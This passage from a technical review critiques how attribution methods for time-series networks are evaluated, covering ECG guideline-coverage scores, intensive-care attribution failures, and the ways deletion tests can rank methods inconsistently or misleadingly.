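The table shows the mean correlation with signal size and the coverage for each condition, in percent. The raw signal, treated as a map, serves as a comparison.

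| Method | Correlation | PR interval (atrioventricular block) | ST segment (ischemia) | QRS complex (right block) | QRS complex (left block) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.00 | 34.0 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Raw signal | 1.00 | 12.2 | 35.1 | 60.7 | 46.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 28.1 | 29.0 | 96.2 | 80.6 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.67 | 50.4 | 4.6 | 97.0 | 93.9 |
| Gradient times input | 0.57 | 56.9 | 47.7 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
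| Deep SHAP | 0.32 | 58.3 | 14.7 | 91.1 | 93.6 |
| Plain gradient | 0.07 | 64.0 | 32.8 | 68.1 | 69.6 |
| Gradient with SIGN | 0.08 | 65.5 | 52.2 | 73.1 | 66.3 |
| SmoothGrad with SIGN | 0.03 | 58.9 | 52.2 | 51.9 | 51.0 |
| LRP, epsilon rule with SIGN | 0.16 | 71.4 | 63.8 | 87.0 | 75.3 |

Methods that multiply by the input do very well on bundle branch blocks, where the guideline region contains the R-peak. On ischemia, however, LRP's epsilon rule places only 4.6 percent of its positive relevance on the ST segment. Testing LRP only on bundle branch block would not reveal this problem.

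Nine of the 13 methods fall below chance on at least one condition. Ischemia accounts for most of these failures. Without ischemia, only three methods would fall below chance: Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad times input on atrioventricular block, and VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies under added noise, on right bundle branch block. Some of the failures on ischemia are small. SmoothGrad, for example, reaches 36.3 percent, compared with 38.1 percent for random scores.

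Gumpfer and colleagues report that the aggregated maps of input-multiplied methods look much the same for all four conditions, with relevance at the R-peak and the T wave. This is an example from real recordings of the complaint that maps look alike for different predictions. But the coverage figures suggest that the maps differ more than they appear to. For atrioventricular block, Gumpfer and colleagues describe the PR interval as essentially without relevance in these maps, yet LRP's epsilon rule places 50.4 percent of its positive relevance there and gradient times input 56.9 percent, compared with 12.2 percent for the raw signal. A high, narrow R-peak may be what stands out visually, while many small scores in the PR interval add up to half the total.

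Signal size alone cannot explain the failure on ischemia either. The raw signal has 35.1 percent of its positive values in the ST region, almost eight times the LRP map's share. Gradient times input also follows the signal closely on ischemia, with a correlation of 0.65, but its coverage is above chance. Deep SHAP follows the signal less closely, with a correlation of 0.31, and its coverage is only 14.7 percent.

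LRP and gradient times input give the same map when every nonlinearity is a ReLU and epsilon is negligible, but Gumpfer and colleagues set epsilon to half a standard deviation. An epsilon this large absorbs relevance where contributions are weak. This may have removed much of the relevance of the ST segment, which would explain the gap between the two methods. The figure of 4.6 percent therefore applies to this setting and may not be typical of LRP. Repeating the analysis with a very small epsilon would test this explanation.

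### The SIGN correction

SIGN keeps the sign of the input but discards its size. Applied to the gradient, it gives

$$R_i = \mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

*Attribution Mask* (2021) had already proposed the same formula for images. In LRP, SIGN changes only the rule for the input layer, according to the PyPI page for the research team's software, *Extended variant of ZeNNit with SIGNed explanations*.

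Suppose the R-peak has a value of 1 and a lowered ST segment has a value of −0.1, and the plain gradient gives them scores of 1 and −5. Gradient times input gives 1 and 0.5, which ranks the R-peak first. Gradient with SIGN gives 1 and 5, which ranks the ST segment first and counts it as evidence for the disease. The positive sign makes sense because lowering the segment further would raise the class score.

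For any nonzero input value, the plain gradient and the gradient with SIGN have the same absolute score. The rise in ST coverage from 32.8 to 52.2 percent therefore comes entirely from changes in which scores are positive. In the example, the plain gradient marks the lowered ST segment with a negative score, which the evaluation discards. Gumpfer and colleagues suggest that SIGN also prevents scores from cancelling when heartbeats are combined, but the evaluation removes negative scores before that step. Many saliency maps show absolute values, and adding SIGN to the gradient would not improve them.

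To compare conditions, Gumpfer and colleagues rescale coverage so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 100 percent:

$$C_{\text{norm}} = 100 \cdot \frac{C - C_{\text{random}}}{100 - C_{\text{random}}}$$

They then rank each method by its score in its worst condition. LRP with SIGN scores highest, at 41.5 percent, followed by SmoothGrad with SIGN (22.9), gradient with SIGN (22.8) and gradient times input (15.5). Without SIGN, LRP's epsilon rule scores −54.0 percent. Ranked by average score, LRP with SIGN still leads, with 60.7 percent, but gradient times input (53.6) beats gradient with SIGN (45.4).

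The researchers also developed SIGN, which they disclose, and they have published their code. The ranking changes little when the region boundaries move by up to 10 of the 500 steps. When the regions are widened by 20 steps on each side, several methods that follow signal size rise above chance, because the regions then include the high-amplitude QRS complex.

SIGN has drawbacks that coverage does not measure. When the gradient is combined with SIGN, its scores no longer add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output. The method also requires a meaningful zero. An ECG has one, the flat line between waves. Blood pressure is always positive, so SIGN would leave its gradient unchanged. If an analyst first subtracts the average, the sign shows only whether a reading is above or below average.

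### Agreement with guidelines and with the network

Gumpfer and colleagues state that they measure agreement with guidelines, not faithfulness. A network may have learned to use other features. For ischemia, it might use the T wave, whose shape can also change when the heart muscle lacks blood, and a faithful map would then get a low score. The regions don't distinguish between leads, so relevance at the right moment in the wrong lead counts as correct. The study also covers only one network design and one dataset.

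The main argument is that a comparison between methods doesn't depend on what the network learned. It is true that the same network can't explain why LRP places 4.6 percent of its relevance on the ST segment and LRP with SIGN places 63.8 percent there. But the lower figure isn't necessarily the mistaken one, because the formulas measure different things and each map could be correct about what it measures. Replacing the ST segment and the R-peak in turn with realistic substitutes would show how much the network depends on each.

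Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, came closer to testing the network itself. They also used PTB-XL, but trained two convolutional networks to predict the height of the P wave, the R-peak or the T wave in each lead. A network that predicts the height of the T wave has to use the T wave, or something closely correlated with it. Yet Integrated Gradients and LRP placed the largest share of relevance on the R-peak in tasks where another wave was the target. They report that only the saliency map peaked near the right wave in all six experiments, but they write in the caption to their results that every method favoured the QRS complex.

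They concede that a network might use the R-peak to find its place within the heartbeat, so some relevance there could be faithful. The test still supports the finding that these methods overstate high peaks, because the target is known. The test doesn't conflict with the plain gradient's poor result on ischemia, because Wagner and colleagues ignored the gradient's sign.

Their results also show that relevance spreads across channels that depend on each other. Only two of the six limb leads are independent, and the other four are linear combinations of those two. Relevance was much less specific to the target lead in the limb leads than in the chest leads, especially V1 to V3. A network can detect the same wave in several limb leads, so the broader map may correctly reflect what the network uses.

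Some evidence has no location that a map could mark. In left bundle branch block, the QRS complex is too wide. A separate test by Wagner and colleagues indicated that the networks used this width, but they note that it is hard to judge from an attribution map whether width matters. Atrioventricular block poses the same difficulty because the evidence is the length of the PR interval. A network could measure this interval from the starts of the P wave and the QRS complex, in which case a faithful map might highlight only those two points.

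### A prediction every five minutes

A monitoring system in intensive care makes a new prediction at every time step, whereas an ECG classifier makes one per recording. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) studied a network that predicts whether circulatory failure will begin within the next 12 hours. Each patient's record covers seven days in 2,016 five-minute steps and has 231 variables, such as vital signs, laboratory values and treatments.

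The network is a small transformer with a causal mask, which gives future steps zero weight so that a prediction can use only present and past values. Yadav and Subbian applied 14 attribution methods to the network, which had an area under the ROC curve of 0.97.

A map for one prediction has $231 \times 2016 = 465{,}696$ scores. Nine of the 14 methods, including Integrated Gradients, the SHAP variants and occlusion, produce a separate map for each of the 2,016 predictions, which comes to about 939 million scores per patient and class. Yadav and Subbian point out that there is no clear way to combine the maps. One could, for example, average them or merge them in a sliding window.

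Combining the maps is difficult because different methods give different information. Suppose a network uses only the current lactate reading. Averaging the maps by clock time highlights lactate throughout the stay, which shows that the variable matters but not when. Aligning them by how long before the prediction each reading was taken highlights only the current reading. This shows how much history the network uses, but it doesn't show which hours of the stay were important.

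### Two patients and two pairs of maps

Yadav and Subbian compared the maps for steps 199 and 200 of one patient and steps 1,099 and 1,100 of another. The maps for consecutive steps differed sharply, although a patient's condition should change little in five minutes. Gradient and SHAP maps gave the highest scores to the current step and highlighted almost nothing earlier, so they didn't show what led up to the failure.

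The evidence for instability is thin, consisting of heatmaps from two patients chosen because their records were complete and contained more than one period of failure. For most methods, the paper shows adjacent maps for only one patient. It doesn't measure how much the maps differ or report whether the predicted risk stayed the same. Some methods, such as Gradient SHAP and permutation, use random draws, but they were not rerun at the same step to show how much of the difference comes from chance.

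Another problem is that all four chosen steps fall during a period of failure, whereas the paper defines the network's task as predicting failure only for patients who are not already in failure. The maps therefore explain outputs outside that task, and the network's good overall accuracy is little evidence that those outputs are accurate.

The sharp differences between maps and the absence of highlighted earlier steps may also be the same finding. If a network uses only the current lactate reading, an exact map marks only step 199 for the prediction at step 199 and only step 200 for the next one. The two maps share no highlighted cell, even though the network used the current reading both times. Aligning the maps by distance from the prediction step would show whether anything else changed.

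A map that marks nothing in the past can also be faithful to the network. Yadav and Subbian define circulatory failure by high lactate together with low blood pressure or the use of certain drugs, so current values may be enough to recognise it. Laboratory values are not measured every five minutes, and many systems fill the gaps by repeating the last result. The current step can then contain a lactate value that is hours old, and if the network uses it, the map marks the present instead of the time of the blood test. Vanishing gradients are a less likely cause than in an LSTM, because a transformer has direct connections to earlier steps. Replacing all values from before the last hour and checking whether the prediction changes would help decide between these explanations.

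### Scores for values the network cannot see

The occlusion, ablation and permutation maps also assigned nonzero scores to readings from after the prediction. Yadav and Subbian treat this as a fault of the methods that violates clinical causality, but it is more puzzling than that, because these methods measure how much the output changes when a value is replaced. If the causal mask works, replacing a future value cannot change the output, so its score must be exactly zero.

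A nonzero score therefore points to a problem elsewhere. The network processes the record in segments of several steps, so if the mask hides only whole segments, a prediction could use later steps in its own segment. That would explain nonzero scores a few steps ahead, but not far into the future. The software may also have combined the outputs of several time steps, or a random component of the network may have been left on. Tiny rounding errors could also fill the grid with a noisy pattern if the colours were rescaled to the largest score, and Yadav and Subbian describe some of these maps as resembling Gaussian noise.

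Changing all the values after step 200 would directly test whether the prediction at step 200 depends on them, but the paper reports no such test. Until someone does it, the scores for those later values are weak evidence against occlusion and may be useful evidence of an error in the model or the code.

### The case for learned masks

Yadav and Subbian prefer Dynamask and ExtremalMask, two methods that learn which values to keep and which to replace. Each produced a single map for the whole stay. In the two patients, these maps changed smoothly over time, and their scores rose before or near the start of the failure.

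The evidence for this preference is visual. Dynamask's training objective rewards smoothness over time, so a smooth map shows that the optimisation worked but is weak evidence about the network. The comparison is also uneven, because Yadav and Subbian compared the maps for two predictions when they assessed gradients and SHAP, but compared neighbouring columns of one map when they assessed the masks. Using one map for the whole stay avoids having to combine maps, but it doesn't show which prediction a highlighted reading affected.

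Other methods that produced one map per stay looked worse. FIT's scores jumped from step to step. RETAIN, a network with its own attention weights, gave high scores to nearly all variables after the failure had begun, a clear example of a broad map. Yadav and Subbian call this a violation of causality, but predictions made after the onset can legitimately use readings taken after it.

They did not retrain the masks with different random seeds or test whether the highlighted readings affected the predictions. A follow-up paper, *Monte Carlo ExtremalMask* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025), criticises ordinary masks for hiding uncertainty. It samples many masks by randomly switching off parts of the network, and reports that the masks vary between samples. Its new training objective penalises this variation. Some of the variation comes from the sampling itself, so it doesn't prove that ordinary masks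 are unstable, but it shows why one smooth mask is not enough evidence. Yadav and Subbian intend their analysis for people who develop and debug models, not for bedside decisions.

### Explaining a change in risk

Clinicians often want to know why a patient's risk has changed. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-XAI*, give the example of a 50 percent risk of sepsis, which is good news if the risk was 90 percent before and bad news if it was 10 percent. They treat the difference between two predictions as the output of a new model and apply ordinary attribution methods to that model.

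For some methods, subtracting the two maps gives the same result. The method must be linear, meaning that its map for the difference of two models is the difference of their maps. If its scores also add up to the output relative to a fixed baseline, the change in risk splits into three parts:

$$f_2 - f_1 = \sum_{\text{new}} R^{(2)} + \sum_{\text{shared}} \big(R^{(2)} - R^{(1)}\big) - \sum_{\text{dropped}} R^{(1)}$$

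The parts come from readings that entered the window, readings that left it and readings in both windows. Integrated Gradients and exact SHAP values meet the conditions, but Dynamask does not. Kim and colleagues found that subtracting Dynamask's maps gave misleading results.

Even an exact subtraction can be hard to read. Suppose the risk score is 0.6 times the latest reading plus 0.3 times the one before and 0.1 times the one before that. If every reading is 4, the risk score stays constant. With a zero baseline, subtracting the maps of two neighbouring predictions gives the newest reading a value of 2.4 and the three earlier ones −1.2, −0.8 and −0.4. These values correctly add up to zero, but the map shows large values even though neither the readings nor the risk score changed.

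Kim and colleagues' proposed method, SWING, avoids this by replacing the zero baseline with earlier windows of the same recording. If the readings are constant, the baseline and the input are identical, so every score is zero. These windows also keep the inputs along the path closer to the data than a zero baseline does, although points between two real windows can still be unrealistic.

Kim and colleagues adapted 14 existing methods to explain changes in predictions and found that Integrated Gradients typically did better than newer methods, including learned masks. This is evidence against Yadav and Subbian's preference, and it is based on measurements rather than the appearance of heatmaps. But SWING is itself an extension of Integrated Gradients, and the ranking depends largely on tests that remove highly scored readings and measure how the prediction changes.

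## Deletion tests and why their rankings conflict

Kim and colleagues ranked Integrated Gradients above learned masks based largely on deletion tests. Most comparisons of attribution methods on real recordings use these tests because nobody knows the correct map, and a deletion test needs only the network's outputs. But different deletion tests often rank different methods first.

### How the test works

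A typical deletion test has five steps:

1. Compute the map for the predicted class and rank the cells by score.
2. Replace the few highest-scored cells with a filler, such as zero, the mean or random noise.
3. Run the network on the altered recording and note the probability of the class.
4. Replace more cells and repeat, until a set share of the recording is gone.
5. Do the same in another order, either lowest-scored first or random, as a control.

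If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly when the highest-scored cells go first and slowly in the control. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, summarise the difference as a degradation score:

$$DS = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big( p^{\text{low}}_i - p^{\text{high}}_i \big)$$

Here $p^{\text{high}}_i$ is the probability after $i$ deletions from the top of the ranking, and $p^{\text{low}}_i$ is the probability after $i$ deletions from the bottom. Suppose the probability starts at 0.9. Deleting the two highest-scored cells lowers it to 0.5 and then 0.3, while deleting the two lowest-scored cells lowers it to 0.85 and then 0.8. The degradation score is $(0.35 + 0.50)/2 = 0.425$. A score of zero means the order made no difference, and a negative score means the cells at the bottom of the ranking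 mattered more.

### Early results and a first repair

Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, adapted the test from images to time series. They used ten one-channel datasets, a small convolutional network, an LSTM and deeper ResNet-type networks. They selected the time steps with scores above a threshold, such as the top tenth, and either set their values to zero or subtracted them from the maximum. In two other versions, they reversed or averaged a short stretch starting at each selected step.

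They concluded that SHAP worked robustly for all models. Their table partly supports this. SHAP is the only one of the five methods whose chosen steps lowered accuracy more than random steps did in all 12 combinations of network and replacement. When zeros replaced the steps, the ResNets' accuracy fell by 0.29 with SHAP's steps and by 0.13 with random ones. But the margin was sometimes very small. Inverting SHAP's steps lowered the small convolutional network's accuracy by 0.46, and inverting random steps lowered it by 0.45, so nearly all of the drop came from the inversion itself.

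The other methods' results depended heavily on the network. DeepLIFT had the largest effect of all (0.48) on the convolutional network when zeros replaced the deleted steps, but its effect on the LSTM was 0.00 with all four replacements. Replacing random steps had an effect of up to 0.23 on the LSTM, so DeepLIFT may have returned no usable scores for that network. LIME did worse than random steps in eight of the 12 combinations.

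Löffler and colleagues scored nine methods on six criteria, including faithfulness, robustness and dependence on the network's weights, and no method did best on all six. They measured faithfulness with two deletion tests that differ only in which cells they replace. One replaces the highest-scored cells wherever they are, and the other replaces a connected stretch around the highest-scored cell.

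The two tests ranked the methods differently. GradCAM, which scores positions in the last convolutional layer and stretches the result to the length of the recording, did best when the cells could be scattered and rather poorly when they had to be connected. A random map scored 0.57 in the scattered test with a TCN on engine-noise data. Löffler and colleagues considered this high enough to cast doubt on the other methods' results.

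Deletion scores also depend on how the network was trained, so they don't measure the explanation method alone. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, improved results on the scattered test, while penalties on large weights tended to improve results on the connected test. On one dataset, the scores changed even though the networks' accuracies were within 1 percent of each other.

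The networks in both papers had never seen recordings with deleted cells, so the drop in accuracy could come from the unfamiliar input. One remedy, ROAR, deletes the same cells from the training data and retrains the network. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023) object in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* that the retrained network may use different cells from the original. For example, if two channels carry the same signal and the original network uses only one, deleting that channel and retraining leaves the accuracy unchanged.

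Their alternative is to prepare the network for deletion from the start. During training, they replaced between 0 and 80 percent of each recording with normally distributed noise, in blocks of one to seven steps, and they used the same noise as the filler in the test. They tested six methods on three networks and three datasets: simulated waves, engine noise and heart recordings. This table shows the area under the curve of the relative drop in class probability on the heart recordings, where higher is better:

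| Method | Bidirectional LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.619 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.326 | 0.313 | 0.581 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.262 | 0.357 | 0.584 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.156 | 0.465 | 0.539 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.165 | 0.280 | 0.441 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| Random scores | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.156 |

Shapley value sampling came first or tied for first in eight of the nine combinations of network and dataset. Kernel SHAP also estimates Shapley values, but it scored below random in four of the nine. This fits the sampling problem other studies found when Kernel SHAP has to score every cell.

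Training on randomly corrupted recordings greatly reduces the problem of off-manifold inputs, but it cannot be applied to a network already in use. The training noise also hits random places, while a test guided by a map may delete all the peaks of a recording and nothing else. In a recording with ten heartbeats, random corruption at the rates Turbé and colleagues used would hit all ten R-peaks only about 1 percent of the time. They therefore overstate their case when they say that any remaining drop must come from lost information because the training and test recordings follow the same distribution.

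They also tested whether the size of a score carries information beyond its rank. If the highlighted cells hold 10 percent of the positive relevance, deleting them should remove roughly 10 percent of what the positive relevance explains. None of the six methods showed this proportionality on any of the networks. They therefore advise using the scores only to rank cells.

### A score that comes from one class

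A network may also associate the filler itself with one of the classes. If it classifies an all-zero recording as class 0, replacing cells with zeros cannot lower the probability of class 0, however important those cells were. In Le Nguyen and Ifrim's experiment, most classifiers confidently assigned all-zero series to a class, which suggests that this problem is common.

Baer and colleagues measured the effect on four real datasets with a ResNet and InceptionTime, another deep convolutional network. They used five attribution methods and six fillers, and they deleted up to half of each recording. Besides the average degradation score, they computed one that penalises differences between classes. For two classes it is

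$$DS_c = \overline{DS} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\overline{DS}_1 - \overline{DS}_0\big|$$

When both classes have the same number of recordings, as in their samples, the adjusted score equals the lower of the two class averages. If a method scores 1 on one class and 0 on the other, its ordinary average is 0.5 and its adjusted score is 0.

On an engine-noise dataset with InceptionTime and zeros as filler, occlusion had an average score of 0.205 but an adjusted score of −0.001, and Integrated Gradients fell from 0.173 to 0.000. Nearly all of the average came from one class, and the order of deletion made no difference for the other. The fillers with the best averages often had the largest gaps between classes. In the wafer data, about nine in ten recordings belong to one class, so a benchmark score based on the natural mix of recordings would mostly reflect that class.

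A different filler changes the result but doesn't reliably remove the gap. Baer and colleagues tried constant fillers from −2 to 2, and the best one varied with the dataset, the network and the attribution method. They recommend reporting results for each class separately and using several fillers that push the prediction towards different classes.

### Known locations and deletion disagree

A method may really work better on one class, so a gap between classes doesn't prove that the test is at fault. To check, the same research group used simulated data in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*. Each series has one channel and 150 steps of random noise, with a signal (a level shift, pulse, sine wave or rising trend) added at a random position.

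In each dataset, the two classes contain the same shape but differ in either its amplitude or its length. In the amplitude contrast, the shape lasts 60 steps in both classes but is twice as strong in class 1. In the length contrast, it is equally strong in both classes but lasts 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1. Four shapes and two contrasts give eight datasets. The study trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime model on each dataset and explained their predictions with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

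It scored every map in two ways. One was the degradation score, with zeros or noise as filler and as many deletions as the signal had steps. The other was the area under the precision-recall curve, rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect map is 1:

$$\text{AUC}' = \frac{\text{AUC} - q}{1 - q}$$

where $q$ is the share of steps that contain the signal.

Explanations scored better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets when judged against the known locations, but better for class 0 in six when judged by deletion. Within a dataset and class, the average rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

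The study averages these class comparisons over both networks, but its detailed results show that the conflict comes mainly from the ResNet. The table gives the scores for sine waves of different amplitude, with zeros as filler. Each cell lists the score for class 0, then class 1.

| Network | Method | Known location | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Plain gradient | 0.219 / 0.357 | 0.511 / 0.043 |
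| ResNet | Integrated Gradients | 0.170 / 0.262 | 0.778 / −0.067 |
| ResNet | Occlusion | 0.308 / 0.681 | 0.561 / 0.231 |
| InceptionTime | Plain gradient | 0.139 / 0.573 | 0.371 / 0.453 |
| InceptionTime | Integrated Gradients | 0.256 / 0.645 | 0.537 / 0.415 |
| InceptionTime | Occlusion | 0.219 / 0.681 | 0.417 / 0.428 |

Averaged over the three methods and both fillers, deletion scores favour class 0 on all six pulse, sine and trend datasets with the ResNet. With InceptionTime, they favour class 1 on five of the eight datasets, and comparison with the known locations also favours class 1 on those five.

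InceptionTime's pattern is what one would expect from a network that measures the strength or length of the signal. Erasing a strong signal makes the recording look like class 0, and erasing a weak one leaves it in class 0. The ResNet seems to do the opposite, classifying heavily altered recordings as class 1.

The filler may contribute to the conflict, because even when it is noise it doesn't match the background. The study standardised each series to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then drew the noise from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. But a level shift of height 2 over 60 of the 150 steps raises the mean and spread of the whole series, so after standardisation the background has a mean of about −0.57 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. The replacement noise is therefore too high and too variable. Drawing it from the background distribution instead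 would show how much of the conflict remains.

Scoring maps against the known signal locations is also imperfect. The study points out that its answer key marks the whole signal as correct, although a network may need only the edges of a level shift. A map that is faithful to such a network gets a low location score in both classes. The results show that deletion tests cannot replace localisation tests, but they don't show which of the two scores is wrong about the networks.

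### Masks learned by deletion

Some methods use deletion to produce the map itself. They search for a mask $m$, with a value between 0 and 1 for every cell, that keeps as little of the recording as possible while preserving the prediction. Such masks are meant as a remedy for broad maps. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, write the general objective as

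$$\min_m \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, f(m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot x^r)\big) + \mathcal{R}(m) + \mathcal{A}(m)$$

Here $x^r$ is the filler and $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell. The term $\mathcal{L}$ penalises any change in the prediction. The sparsity term $\mathcal{R}$ grows with the number of cells kept, and the smoothness term $\mathcal{A}$ penalises masks that change abruptly between consecutive time steps.

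The methods differ mainly in the filler. Dynamask blurs each channel over time, and ExtrMask trains a neural network to produce a filler, which tends to be close to zero. Liu and colleagues object that a blurred value may still contain the signal, while values near zero may lie outside the data. Their own method, ContraLSP, trains the filler to resemble recordings unlike the one being explained. It also replaces the ordinary mask values with noisy gates:

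$$m = \min\big(1, \max(0, \mu' + \varepsilon)\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \delta^2)$$

A gate with $\mu'$ well above 1 stays open regardless of the noise, and one with $\mu'$ well below 0 stays closed. The sparsity term penalises the expected number of open gates, which pushes most gates towards 0. A small network learns the trend of the recording and uses it to smooth $\mu'$, so there is no separate smoothness penalty.

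On simulated data in which only a few time steps matter, Dynamask had an area of 0.99 under the precision curve and 0.67 under the recall curve, and ExtrMask had 1.00 and 0.88. Integrated Gradients had 1.00 and 0.13, so its map was not broad on this task, and the masks' advantage was in recall. Part of that advantage may come from the scale of the scores. If the area averages over fixed cut-offs, as in Zheng and colleagues' tests, a mask with values near 1 exceeds nearly all of them, while a map with the same ranking but a few very large scores does not.

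The extra terms can also make a map sharp when the network's reasoning is not. Suppose a network adds up 100 cells, each of which contributes 0.01 to an output of 1, and the filler is zero. If the mask keeps a share $s$ of the cells, the output is $s$. With a squared error and a sparsity weight of $\alpha$, the objective is

$$(1 - s)^2 + \alpha s$$

which is smallest at $s = 1 - \alpha/2$. With $\alpha = 1.8$ the best mask keeps ten cells, and with $\alpha = 0.2$ it keeps 90. Any ten cells do equally well. If the gates are open or closed and a smoothness term penalises jumps, the best choice is a block of ten neighbouring cells at one end of the recording. The heatmap would show a crisp event, although the network used every cell equally. Anyone who uses such a mask should vary the sparsity weight and the random seed to see whether the highlighted block stays where it is.

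### When positive and negative effects cancel

Many deletion tests remove all the top cells at once and compare the prediction before and after. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, show that this can put a poor map ahead of a perfect one. Suppose a network's probability for a class is 0.5 plus the contributions of four cells, which are +0.30, −0.30, +0.05 and +0.05. The probability is 0.6. Each map may nominate two cells for deletion:

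| Map | Cells deleted | Probability at each step | Change from start to end | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effects | +0.30, −0.30 | 0.60 → 0.30 → 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Small effects, same sign | +0.05, +0.05 | 0.60 → 0.55 → 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The map that correctly identifies the two largest effects scores zero because those effects cancel, while the map that misses both scores higher. Integrated Gradients is exposed to this problem when the test ranks cells by absolute score, because the ranking then mixes evidence for and against the class. Learned masks are less exposed if they mostly keep the cells that support the prediction.

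The proposed measure, cumulative prediction difference, deletes the cells one by one and adds up the changes:

$$\text{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\lVert F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1}) \big\rVert_1$$

Here $F$ returns the probabilities of all classes and $x_k$ is the recording after $k$ deletions. In a two-class problem each change counts twice, once per class, so the maps in the example would score 1.2 and 0.2.

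Jang and colleagues compared both kinds of test on MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records. The network is a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, and it uses 48 hours of data on 32 variables to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. All results here use zeros as filler.

| Method | Predictions unchanged after deleting 20% | Loss of confidence after deleting 20%, in points | CPD, 50 cells |
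|---|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | 92.1% | 12.7 | 0.013 |
| ExtrMask | 93.2% | 23.4 | 0.204 |
| DeepLIFT | 97.4% | 0.0 | 0.142 |
| Gradient SHAP | 97.5% | 0.6 | 0.327 |
| Integrated Gradients | 97.4% | 0.1 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.4 | 0.366 |

The learned masks clearly do better when all cells are deleted at once. Under the cumulative measure, Integrated Gradients beats ExtrMask, and beats ContraLSP by a wide margin. Another comparison supports the cancellation explanation. When Jang and colleagues deleted the top 10 percent of cells ranked by absolute Integrated Gradients scores, 97.4 percent of predictions stayed the same, compared with 93.0 percent for ExtrMask. When they ranked cells by signed scores instead, which put evidence for the class first, the figure fell to 85.5 percent. Changing how the cells were sorted was enough to move Integrated Gradients from behind ExtrMask to ahead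 of it.

Cancellation may not explain all of ContraLSP's fall from first to last. One test deletes 50 of the grid's 1,536 cells, or about 3 percent, while the other covers 20 percent. ContraLSP's gates also push scores to exactly 0 or 1. If hundreds of cells tie at 1, the software's tie-breaking method determines which 50 the test deletes. Repeating the test many times with the tied cells shuffled would show how much tie-breaking affects the result.

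### Segments that keep their values

The TIMING method changes the path of Integrated Gradients. With a zero baseline, the ordinary path shrinks the whole recording towards zero in proportion, so the relations between time steps never break. TIMING keeps random stretches at their real values and moves only the rest:

$$\text{score}_i = x_i \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_M\!\left[ \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\alpha M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot x\big) \,\Big|\, M_i = 1 \right] d\alpha$$

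The mask $M$ is 0 in the stretches that keep their values and 1 elsewhere. Each cell's score averages only over masks in which that cell's value changes. In the main setting, the method draws 50 stretches of 10 to 48 hours, each within one variable. It draws a new mask at every point on the path, so it takes about as much compute as ordinary Integrated Gradients. However, it loses completeness, meaning that its scores need not add up to the change in output.

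About half of the small improvement comes from keeping stretches of cells instead of single cells. Keeping random single cells raised the cumulative score from 0.342 to at most 0.354, and keeping stretches raised it to 0.366. When the test replaced deleted cells with averages instead of zeros, the whole improvement shrank to the difference between 0.172 and 0.177, each with a standard error of 0.011. TIMING moves cells towards zero, so a test that replaces deleted cells with zeros favours it. On simulated boiler faults, the gain was large with either replacement. With zeros, for example, the score rose from 0.752 to 1.578.

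### What the cumulative measure rewards

The sum of the changes is never smaller than the change in the prediction from start to end, and it grows whenever the prediction moves back and forth. Jang and colleagues concede that a method can inflate the sum by alternating positive and negative cells, and they ask that nobody use the signs to order the cells.

A deletion score can depend on the order in which equally important cells are deleted. Suppose that four cells contribute +2, +2, −2 and −2 to the log-odds of a class. The contributions sum to zero, so the probability is 0.5. The cells are equally important, so any order is a correct ranking. Deleting the two positive cells first gives probabilities of 0.12, 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50, and the absolute changes add up to 0.96. Alternating the signs gives 0.12, 0.50, 0.12 and 0.50, and the changes add up to 1.52. The second score is 58 percent higher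 because alternating keeps the probability away from zero, where each deletion would change it less.

Scattered deletions could also raise the score by creating sudden jumps in the input. Replacing ten isolated steps in a channel with zeros creates twenty jumps, while replacing ten neighbouring steps creates two. A network that responds to jumps will react more often to the scattered version, so a map with scattered high scores could beat one with a compact block. The comparison on intensive-care data has no row for cells deleted in random order. Such a row would show how much jumps alone raise the score.

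On the simulated data in the same paper, the measure also ranks methods differently from localisation scores. On one dataset, ContraLSP had a larger area than Integrated Gradients under both the precision curve (0.970 against 0.918) and the recall curve (0.851 against 0.433), but its cumulative score was lower (0.158 against 0.196). Jang and colleagues argue that the network may not use all the planted cells. This is possible, but a measure that gives higher scores for back-and-forth movement would produce the same result.

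The cancellation argument follows from arithmetic and does not depend on the new measure. Earlier tests in which learned masks outperformed Integrated Gradients are therefore weak evidence about faithfulness. The result of 0.342 against 0.204 is not strong evidence for the opposite ranking either. Deleting positive and negative cells in separate runs would avoid both cancellation and alternation, but it would require masks that record a sign.

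### Gait, heart and audio recordings

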